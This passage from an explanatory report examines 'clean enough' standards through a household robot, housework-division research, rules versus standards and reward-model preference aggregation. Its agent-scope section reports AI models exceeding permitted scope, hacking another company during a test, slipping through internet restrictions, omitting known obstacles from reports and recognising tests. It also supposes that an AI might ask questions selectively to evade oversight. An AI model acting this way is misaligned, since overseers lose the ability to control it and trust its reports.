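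Wang also considers a more ambitious possibility, in which an agent resolves a hard choice by revising its own objectives. No known technology lets an agent do this the way people do. It would also be risky, because an agent that can change its objectives may end up with ones that nobody wanted, and people may want to keep some decisions for themselves. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build such agents.

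### When a question is worth asking

Whether the robot should ask depends on how much the question costs compared with the mistakes it might prevent. Suppose the robot has wiped the worktop once and can either stop or start a second, noisier clean. Let p be the probability that Ana would accept the worktop as it is. If the robot stops and she wouldn't have accepted it, she loses L. If it carries on and she would have, the needless noise costs her W. A question costs her c, and her answer tells the robot what to do. The expected losses are then:

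- Stop: (1 − p) × L
- Carry on: p × W
- Ask: c

The robot should ask when c is lower than both of the other losses. With L = 10, W = 2 and c = 1, this gives:

| Chance that Ana would accept the worktop | Stop | Carry on | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.6 | 1 | Carry on |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Stop |

Asking is best whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.9. The robot's best guess does worst when stopping and carrying on have the same expected loss, which happens at p = L/(L + W). At that point, the loss is

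L × W/(L + W),

or about 1.67 in the example. If a question costs more than this, perhaps because Ana is asleep, the robot should never ask.

The robot should also never ask a question when one of the two mistakes does little enough harm. If a needless clean is a loss of only 0.5 to Ana, the formula gives about 0.48, which is less than the loss from asking. Crumbs are usually like this. Another wipe is little trouble, so the robot should keep wiping until the worktop is clearly clean enough, and the borderline cases don't matter much.

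For the unlabelled jar, by contrast, suppose the harm to Ana is 50 if the robot throws it away by mistake, 2 if it keeps it by mistake, and again 1 if it asks a question. The robot should leave the jar alone if the chance that she wants it gone is below 50%, throw it away without asking if the chance is above 98%, and ask if the chance is in between, even if it is 90% sure she wants it gone.

One answer may also apply to many evenings. At p = 0.95, the burden of asking outweighs the benefit for a single evening. But if Ana's answer holds for a month, the benefit could be up to 0.5 on each of 30 evenings.

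These calculations put every loss on one scale, which people can't do in a hard choice. The robot could repeat the calculation with each weighting on Wang's panel, but if the weightings lead to different actions, it needs another rule, such as asking whenever a mistake would be hard to undo.

The calculations also assume that Ana has an answer. When a robot gives "she'll accept it" a probability of 0.5, Ana may have a definite view that the robot doesn't know. She may have no view yet, in which case the question lets her form one. Or she may not care either way, and then the question wastes her time. Wang points out that a probability near 0.5 doesn't distinguish between these cases. Wang's distinction is useful in practice because a robot that could recognise indifference would interrupt her less.

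Counting questions is a poor way to judge whether a robot is asking well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its aims match its user's, because an AI with different aims has more to lose from being overruled. But they note that a system could exploit this by asking only when it is likely to get an answer that suits its aims. For example, Ana's robot might ask about the tea towels every evening but never mention the jar.

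### Knowing when to stop and what to leave alone

Read literally, "clean enough" sets only a minimum, so a spotless kitchen meets it, and so does one where the robot has thrown out all the food. Ana's request also has two implied terms. By "enough", she means that the robot needn't go much further, and she assumes it will leave her other things alone.

A robot can therefore fail her by doing too little or too much:

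| Situation | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| The grease stays on after one wipe | It gives up on the hob | It uses a cleaner that damages the hob |
| The degreaser is in a locked cupboard | It stops without telling Ana | It forces the lock |
| It has trodden crumbs into the hall | It leaves them there | It tidies away the papers on the hall table |

Developers of AI agents face both problems. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools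 and services even when that might be unsafe.

The same model had improved on "model laziness", which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model "hits friction".

Persistence doesn't always conflict with staying within scope. A robot can wipe a greasy hob ten times without going near the cupboard. The difficulty comes from obstacles that might also be limits. If the cupboard is locked to keep children away from the degreaser, Ana would be happy for the robot to fetch the key, but the lock may be there to keep the robot out. A model that is rewarded in training for getting past obstacles in general may learn to get past limits too. This is one possible explanation of why GPT-6.1 Astra improved in one respect and got worse in the other,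 though OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause.

More serious cases had occurred that summer. Mint reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. No competent person would have thought this was part of the task. The week before OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it had also paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

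Developers can test explicit limits more easily than implied ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and respecting warnings. Testers can check whether a model ignored a warning, but before checking whether it respected an unstated limit, they have to agree on what the limit was.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI also built a central system that monitors its models and can stop them. Like locking the cupboard and installing a camera in Ana's kitchen, both measures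 make OpenAI less dependent on the models' own judgement about scope.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems no better than GPT-6 Astra at behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. If models behave better when they recognise a test, similar scores could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use.

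When reporting on their work, both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating why. These omissions do more damage when a user has left the standard to the AI. Ana could check a limit of 30 crumbs by counting them herself, but if she asks only for "clean enough", she relies on the robot to tell her where it had to compromise. If it reports that the kitchen is clean without mentioning that it gave up on the grease behind the hob, she has no reason to look there.

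## People with different standards

Ana shares her kitchen with Ben, who also wants it clean enough but tolerates more mess. Suppose mess grows by 1 unit a day, and whoever cleans removes all of it. Ana cleans when it reaches 3, and Ben would clean when it reached 5. Ana therefore cleans every third day, and the mess never reaches 5, so Ben never cleans, though he would clean every fifth day if he lived alone. He may believe that the kitchen rarely needs cleaning.

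Ana would still do all the cleaning even if the gap were smaller, with Ben's cut-off at 4 instead of 5. If she raised her own cut-off to 4 and his stayed at 5, she would only go from cleaning every third day to every fourth, and he would still do nothing. Ben would take over only if her cut-off rose above his, and then he would do all the work.

They could instead take turns, each starting at their own cut-off. The mess rises to 3 and Ana cleans, then it rises to 5 and Ben cleans. Over 120 days, the possible arrangements compare as follows, with the mess measured each day before any cleaning:

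| Arrangement | Ana's cleans | Ben's cleans | Average mess | Highest mess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turns, each with their own cut-off | 40 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Turns, each with their own cut-off | 15 | 15 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Turns, both at 4 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Turns, both at 3 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 3 |

If Ana and Ben take turns, each cleaning at their own cut-off, they clean equally often, but Ana lives with more mess, above her cut-off of 3 on two days in every eight. Ben also clears 5 units each time and Ana clears 3, so their work is equal only if a clean takes the same effort however dirty the kitchen is. A shared cut-off of 4 gives them the same number of cleans each, with a lower peak and slightly less mess on average.

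### From beehives to shared flats

Alberts, Tracy and Trethewey (2011), in *An Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor*, use this mechanism to explain who does the housework. They argue that people have different response thresholds, meaning the amount of mess it takes to make them act. In their example, one partner empties the wastebasket when the rubbish gets near the rim. The other would wait until rubbish spilled onto the floor, so the first partner always empties it.

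The idea comes from research on insects. Alberts came across it while reading about ants and bees for pleasure, according to *Cleaning conflict*, a Kansas State University news release (Sharp, 2012). Some bees start making honey after a small drop in the hive's supply. Their work keeps the supply high enough that bees with higher thresholds rarely or never join in.

Insect researchers don't usually assume a sharp cut-off. In a common model, an insect with threshold θ starts a task with probability

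sⁿ/(sⁿ + θⁿ),

where s is how urgent the task has become and n is how sharply the insect responds. As *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* explains, a neglected task becomes more urgent until someone attends to it. Suppose we apply the formula to Ana and Ben when the mess is at 3. Ana starts cleaning with probability 0.5. If n is 2, Ben starts with probability 0.26, so he would do a fair share of the work. If n is 8, his probability is below 0.02. Ana therefore ends up with all the cleaning only if both of them have fairly sharp cut-offs. Two people with vaguer cut-offs would share the work more, even with the same gap between them.

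Different thresholds don't fully explain how work is divided, even in ants. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked 120 colonies that contained either one type of ant or an equal mix of two. A model in which the two types had different thresholds predicted that they would behave less alike in mixed colonies than in separate ones. This was true of ants that differed in body type, but mixing had no effect on ants that differed in age, and it made genetically different ants behave more alike. The researchers could account for all the patterns only by also letting the adults differ in how efficiently they worked and the larvae in how much work they created. Similarly, in a kitchen, Ana may clean more because she is faster at it, or because Ben cooks with more oil.

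Alberts and colleagues think the pattern becomes harder to change because people also talk about who does what. Someone who always does a chore gets better at it, and both partners come to see it as that person's job. The theory borrows from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who argued that couples feel grateful only for work beyond what they expect of each other. Once cleaning is Ana's job, Ben doesn't see it as a favour, and he may feel that he is doing her one if she asks him to clean.

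Ben may also say that the mess doesn't bother him, so he shouldn't have to deal with it. Alberts and colleagues quote a husband who told his wife that he had never asked her to cook gourmet dinners or mop twice a week. They answer that much housework isn't a choice, because somebody has to buy food and wash clothes. That is a good answer for the cleaning Ben would need if he lived alone, but a weaker one for the extra cleaning that only Ana wants.

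### What flatmates report

Riforgiate (2011), in *Testing Thresholds in the Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor*, tested the theory on 467 American students who lived with a flatmate of the same sex, so a difference in sex couldn't explain who did the cleaning. The students rated how much seven things, such as dirty dishes and unemptied rubbish, would bother them, and said whether they or their flatmate would mind more. They also estimated how many minutes they and their flatmate had each spent on six chores in the previous week.

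The more the students minded mess compared with their flatmates, the larger their share of the chores (a correlation of 0.47). The difference in thresholds accounts for about 22% of the variation in that share. Larger differences, in either direction, went with more frequent conflict (a correlation of 0.24) and less satisfaction with the flatmate (−0.31). An earlier study by O'Colmain and Alberts, of 99 pairs of student flatmates, also found more conflict between people whose thresholds differed.

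These results fit the mechanism, but one student in each flat supplied all the data, including the flatmate's threshold and minutes. Someone who feels overworked might overstate her own share and how little her flatmate cares. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show whether a low threshold leads people to clean more or cleaning more makes them notice mess.

In Riforgiate's data, students who minded mess more than their flatmates were more likely to say that they got the better deal. This goes against the theory, which predicts that they would feel they got a worse deal because they do more of the work. Riforgiate also predicted that students who described themselves in feminine terms would spend more time on chores than those who described themselves in masculine terms, but her data did not support this.

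Two people with the same threshold can still do unequal amounts of work. Alberts and colleagues describe group discussions with 33 students in which the men talked about cleaning when the place looked dirty, while the women more often cleaned on a schedule. Suppose Ana and Ben would both find a mess level of 5 unacceptable, but Ana cleans every fourth day out of habit. The mess never reaches 5, so Ben never cleans. If Ana gave up the schedule, they would both notice the mess on the same day.

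### Whose kitchen it is

Women in Riforgiate's study minded undone chores more than men did. They averaged 3.57 and men averaged 4.15 on a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean minding more. Alberts and colleagues suggest that small differences in sense of smell and attention to detail, along with upbringing, could produce such a gap. It could also arise because women expect other people to judge them by a stricter standard.

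Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner (2021), in *Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations*, tested whether men and women perceive mess differently. They showed people a photograph of a small living room and kitchen, in either a messy or a fairly tidy version, and said at random that the room belonged to "John" or to "Jennifer". According to the researchers' summary of the study, the 327 men and 295 women rated the mess in the same way, so the men could see it as well as the women could.

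Participants judged the tidy room less clean when it was Jennifer's rather than John's, and thought visitors would disapprove of it more. For the messy room, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Participants rated John's character lower than Jennifer's, perhaps because they thought of men as lazy, but they didn't expect visitors to judge him more harshly. They also considered Jennifer more responsible for cleaning, especially if she worked full-time and lived with a spouse.

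A much larger experiment found no stricter standard for women. Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, showed each of 2,994 Americans AI-generated pictures of five rooms and of someone who lived in each one. The respondents rated women's rooms as no messier than men's and didn't expect visitors to think worse of the women. But they did give women more responsibility for cleaning, mostly when both spouses worked full-time, and female respondents did this more than male ones.

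Pessin and Munger think the two studies disagree because of their methods. A name may call up a stereotype that a photograph of a particular person doesn't, and someone rating five rooms that differ in many ways may pay less attention to the occupant's sex. The choice of rooms may also explain the disagreement. A stricter cut-off changes the verdict only on borderline rooms, and the first experiment found its clearest effect in a room that was only relatively clean. Pessin and Munger's tidy rooms were nearly spotless, averaging 2.9 out of 100 for messiness, and their messy rooms scored around 80. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people borderline rooms.

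The second experiment also shows that people adjust their judgement to the cause of the mess. Respondents rated children's mess as worse than adults' (81 against 77), but expected visitors to judge the occupant less harshly for it.

This evidence makes Ana's cut-off of 3 harder to interpret. She may like a cleaner kitchen than Ben does. Or she may expect visitors to blame her for the state of the kitchen, and would be happy with 5 if they blamed Ben equally. In that case, asking her to relax her standard would mean asking her to accept the blame.

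### What the disagreement is about

Suppose Ben says the kitchen is clean and Ana says it isn't. They may be disagreeing about a fact. Perhaps Ben hasn't seen the grease behind the kettle, or thinks raw chicken juice is harmless once it dries. Ana can show him the grease, and a food safety authority's advice should settle the question about the chicken.

Ana and Ben might also agree on every fact and still react differently. Ana can't relax in a room with crumbs on the worktop, but Ben can. If they contradict each other and neither seems to be mistaken, linguists call it *faultless disagreement*. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that whether people see a disagreement as faultless depends on who is speaking and on the listener's attitudes to the subject, as well as on the words used. So Ana, who cares about hygiene, may think Ben is wrong, while he thinks they merely have different tastes.

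A third possibility is that they disagree about how to use the word "clean". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) starts with an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary meets cannibals who use the word "good" for praise, as he does, but apply it to very different people and actions. If they mean different things by the word, both sides could be saying something true, yet they seem to disagree. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree without asserting incompatible things. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett say that speakers in such cases negotiate how to use their words, including how to make vague ones precise.

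If Ana and Ben have agreed that everyone must leave the kitchen clean, the meaning of "clean" determines whether Ben has broken the agreement. Ordinary usage leaves borderline cases open, so a dictionary won't help them. They have to choose a meaning that suits the purpose of their agreement.

In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, the philosopher Teresa Marques doubts that this explains disputes about values. She argues that a negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a dispute. Ana and Ben can test whether their dispute is about the word by using two words. They could call a kitchen "Ana-clean" if its mess is below 3 and "Ben-clean" if it is below 5. They would then agree about which words fit the kitchen. If they still argue, their dispute is about how dirty the kitchen may get and who has to clean it, and not only about the word "clean".

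Most arguments between flatmates probably survive this test. More information settles a disagreement about facts, and a definition settles one about what the word means. But if Ana and Ben want different things, they have to find an arrangement both can accept.

### Living with two cut-offs

Discussing housework may not change who does it. Riforgiate describes a 1994 programme in which Hawkins and colleagues encouraged couples to discuss their housework. By the end, the gap between the partners had widened in many couples, and the men reported doing less than before. Riforgiate said in 2012 that such discussions had improved relationships but not the division of labour. One explanation is that a discussion doesn't change what each person notices. Ben can sincerely promise to clean when the kitchen needs it and still wait until the mess reaches 5.

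If Ana lowers her standard by raising her cut-off to 5, she and Ben will want to clean on the same day, and they can take turns, doing 12 cleans each. Ana gives up the most, since she lives with more mess than she wants on two days out of five. If Ben adopts her cut-off instead, he does 20 cleans, close to the 24 he would do if he lived alone. People who think Ana is asking a lot of him often compare those 20 with the zero he does now.

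**Paying.** Suppose they hire a cleaner for £10 a visit. Ana wants 40 visits in 120 days, at a total cost of £400. An equal split would cost Ben £200, which is less than the £240 he would pay for 24 visits if he lived alone. He could still object that he is paying for visits he doesn't want. They could meet this objection by sharing the first 24 visits equally and having Ana pay for the other 16:

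- Ben pays 12 × £10 = £120.
- Ana pays 12 × £10 + 16 × £10 = £280.

They could divide the cleaning in the same way, with 12 cleans for Ben and 28 for Ana. Each would then save £120, or 12 cleans, compared with living alone. But this split assumes that Ben's standard is low because he doesn't care, not because he has learned that someone else will clean. It also gives him a reason to claim that he would be happy with even more mess. And if visitors would blame Ana for a dirty kitchen, she is doing extra cleaning to avoid a judgement that Ben escapes.

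Ana and Ben could divide the space, with a worktop and cupboard each. Each could then keep to their own cut-off without having to persuade the other. This suits a difference in taste, but it doesn't work for anything that spreads, such as smells, mice and bacteria. They also can't divide the sink if the flat has only one.

They could agree on a number, such as a mess of 4, or on something easier to check, such as an empty sink by ten every evening. Ben could then go by the clock instead of having to notice that the kitchen is dirty. Neither of them can call the other's standard unreasonable, because the agreed number is neither person's standard. The rule may still give silly results, such as Ben breaking it by leaving a pan to soak overnight.

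A third flatmate could decide whether the kitchen is clean enough whenever Ana and Ben disagree. She can allow for the soaking pan, or for the fact that Ben has been ill. But Ben can't be sure in advance what she will decide, and she has her own cut-off for "clean enough".

### Precise rules and open standards

People who write laws must choose between setting a number and leaving the decision to a judge. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. He calls the first a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what it forbids. He calls the second a standard, a narrower use of the word than in this report, because someone decides what it forbids only after a driver has acted.

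Kaplow's main point is that rules and standards differ in when people decide what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to use, because under a standard every driver has to predict what a court would say, and every court has to work it out. So the more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for a rule.

Suppose Ana and Ben would need an hour to agree on a precise rule. After that, checking it takes 1 minute each evening, whereas arguing about "clean enough" takes 5. The rule saves 4 minutes an evening and pays for itself after

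60/(5 − 1) = 15 evenings.

If the rule's occasional silly results are as bad as losing 2 minutes an evening on average, the rule takes 30 evenings to break even. A rule therefore makes sense for the washing-up, but "leave it decent" will do for the kitchen after their annual party.

Kaplow argues that rules need not be cruder than standards. They often seem so because people compare a simple rule with a sophisticated application of a standard. Ana and Ben could write a rule with exceptions for soaking pans, illness and late shifts. It would fit more cases, but it would take longer to write and be harder to remember. A standard can also turn into a rule over time. If the third flatmate decides that pans may soak overnight but not for two nights, and everyone treats her decision as binding from then on, they have a rule about pans.

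Both "leave the sink empty" and "clean enough" require judgement. Under the first, someone still has to decide whether a sink with one teaspoon in it is empty. But such borderline cases are likely to come up less often than under "clean enough", and they matter less.

### How clean is clean?

The United States has had a similar argument over Superfund, the programme Congress created in 1980 to clean up land contaminated with hazardous waste. Removing the last traces of a chemical can be extremely expensive or impossible. The companies that pay for the work want to know when they can stop, while the people who live nearby want to know whether they are safe. Officials, companies and residents have long summed up the dispute as "how clean is clean?"

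The law requires that a clean-up protect human health and the environment, which is an open standard. Section 300.430 of the National Contingency Plan, the regulation that applies the law, adds numbers for substances that may cause cancer. Acceptable exposure levels are generally those that give a person an extra lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. These are upper-bound estimates, so the true risk is probably lower. Officials start from 1 in 1,000,000 where no other legal limit is available or protective enough, and may then accept a higher risk within the range if site conditions justify it.

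If 10,000 people were exposed for the assumed period, the estimate would be one extra case of cancer at the upper limit of the range and a hundredth of a case at the lower limit. In *Ohio v. EPA* (1993), several states argued that no risk above 1 in 1,000,000 could be acceptable. A federal appeals court upheld the range, on the grounds that a higher risk within it could still be consistent with protecting human health.

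The upper limit isn't perfectly sharp either. In a 1991 memorandum, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, said the limit was "not a discrete line" and that officials could accept an estimate slightly above it at some sites. The estimate also depends on who officials assume will use the land. Soil that is clean enough for a car park may not be clean enough for a garden where children play, so people who agree on an acceptable risk can still disagree about how much soil to dig up.

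The procedure for choosing a clean-up plan partly resembles Simon's satisficing with several requirements. A plan must normally pass two tests: it must protect health and the environment, and it must comply with other relevant laws. Officials then use five further criteria, including cost and how long the results will last, to compare the plans that pass. Finally, they consider whether the state and the local community accept the plan.

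Ana and Ben could copy this arrangement. Below a mess of 3, neither may complain. At 5, whoever's turn it is has to clean that day. In between, that person may decide whether to clean, taking account of visitors, illness and work. They would need to agree only on the two thresholds, which should be easier than agreeing on a single one. But they may still argue about the cases in between, as people do about Superfund sites.

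### One machine for several people

Suppose Ana and Ben buy a robot that does all the cleaning. If Ben wanted a high cut-off only to avoid the work, the robot can clean whenever the mess reaches 3 and both will be satisfied. A compromise cut-off of 4 would make Ana worse off without benefiting Ben.

But perhaps Ben hates the noise and wants the robot to run no more than once every five days, while Ana won't accept a mess above 3. A robot that averages their cut-offs will clean when the mess reaches 4, which is too dirty for her and too often for him. It might do better to clean every third day while Ben is at work. Averaging misses this solution because it ignores their reasons for choosing 3 and 5.

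Developers of language models run into the same problem when they train one reward model on judgements from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the usual method of learning from comparisons combines different people's preferences according to a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's score under this rule depends on how often people prefer it to each of the others. Suppose 100 users compare three ways of cleaning:

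| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Thorough clean with bleach | Light wipe | No cleaning |
| 40 | Light wipe | No cleaning | Thorough clean with bleach |

The thorough clean wins 60 comparisons against the light wipe and 60 against no cleaning, for a total of 120. The light wipe wins 40 against the thorough clean and 100 against no cleaning, for a total of 140, so it comes first even though 60 users prefer the thorough clean. If the developers had left out "no cleaning", which nobody ranks first, the thorough clean would have won by 60 to 40.

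The light wipe could be a sensible compromise. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 users would rather have a dirty kitchen than the smell of bleach. But comparisons can't show whether the 60 find a light wipe acceptable. If they don't, the model has chosen something that most of its users find unacceptable.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why labellers disagreed about which of two language model answers was better. Most disagreements came from things like an unclear request or different tastes in style, not from mistakes. The researchers also found that standard reward models don't properly distinguish an answer that everyone slightly prefers from one that divides people. Collecting more labels would make the average more precise, but the average wouldn't suit anyone better.

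Whom the developers ask also matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recorded who gave each rating, so other researchers can study the differences between raters instead of averaging them away. The ranking of the models changed depending on which group's ratings they used.

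A chatbot can often avoid choosing between its users, because it can give Ana one answer and Ben another. Some household robots also adapt to individuals. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learns from a few examples where a person keeps things. A language model turns the examples into general rules, such as putting light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the wardrobe. In a test on written scenarios, the rules gave the right place for 91.2% of objects that weren't in the examples. The real robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

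This works well for one person's clothes, but Ana and Ben share a kitchen worktop, and the robot can't both wipe it for her and leave it alone for him. Even if the robot learns exactly what each of them wants, somebody still has to decide what it should do when they want different things. It could follow each person's standard on their own shelves and an agreed rule for everything they share. A good human cleaner would probably ask them for such a rule instead of choosing one herself.

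The robot should also be careful about learning their standards by watching them. If it had observed the kitchen before it took over the cleaning, it would have seen Ana clean 40 times, always at a mess of 3, and Ben not at all. It could estimate Ana's cut-off well, but because the mess never rose above 3, it couldn't tell whether Ben's was 4, 5 or 50. If it treated the cleaning it had seen as the household's standard, it would adopt Ana's. To learn what Ben would accept, it would have to ask him or let the kitchen get dirtier than Ana would accept.
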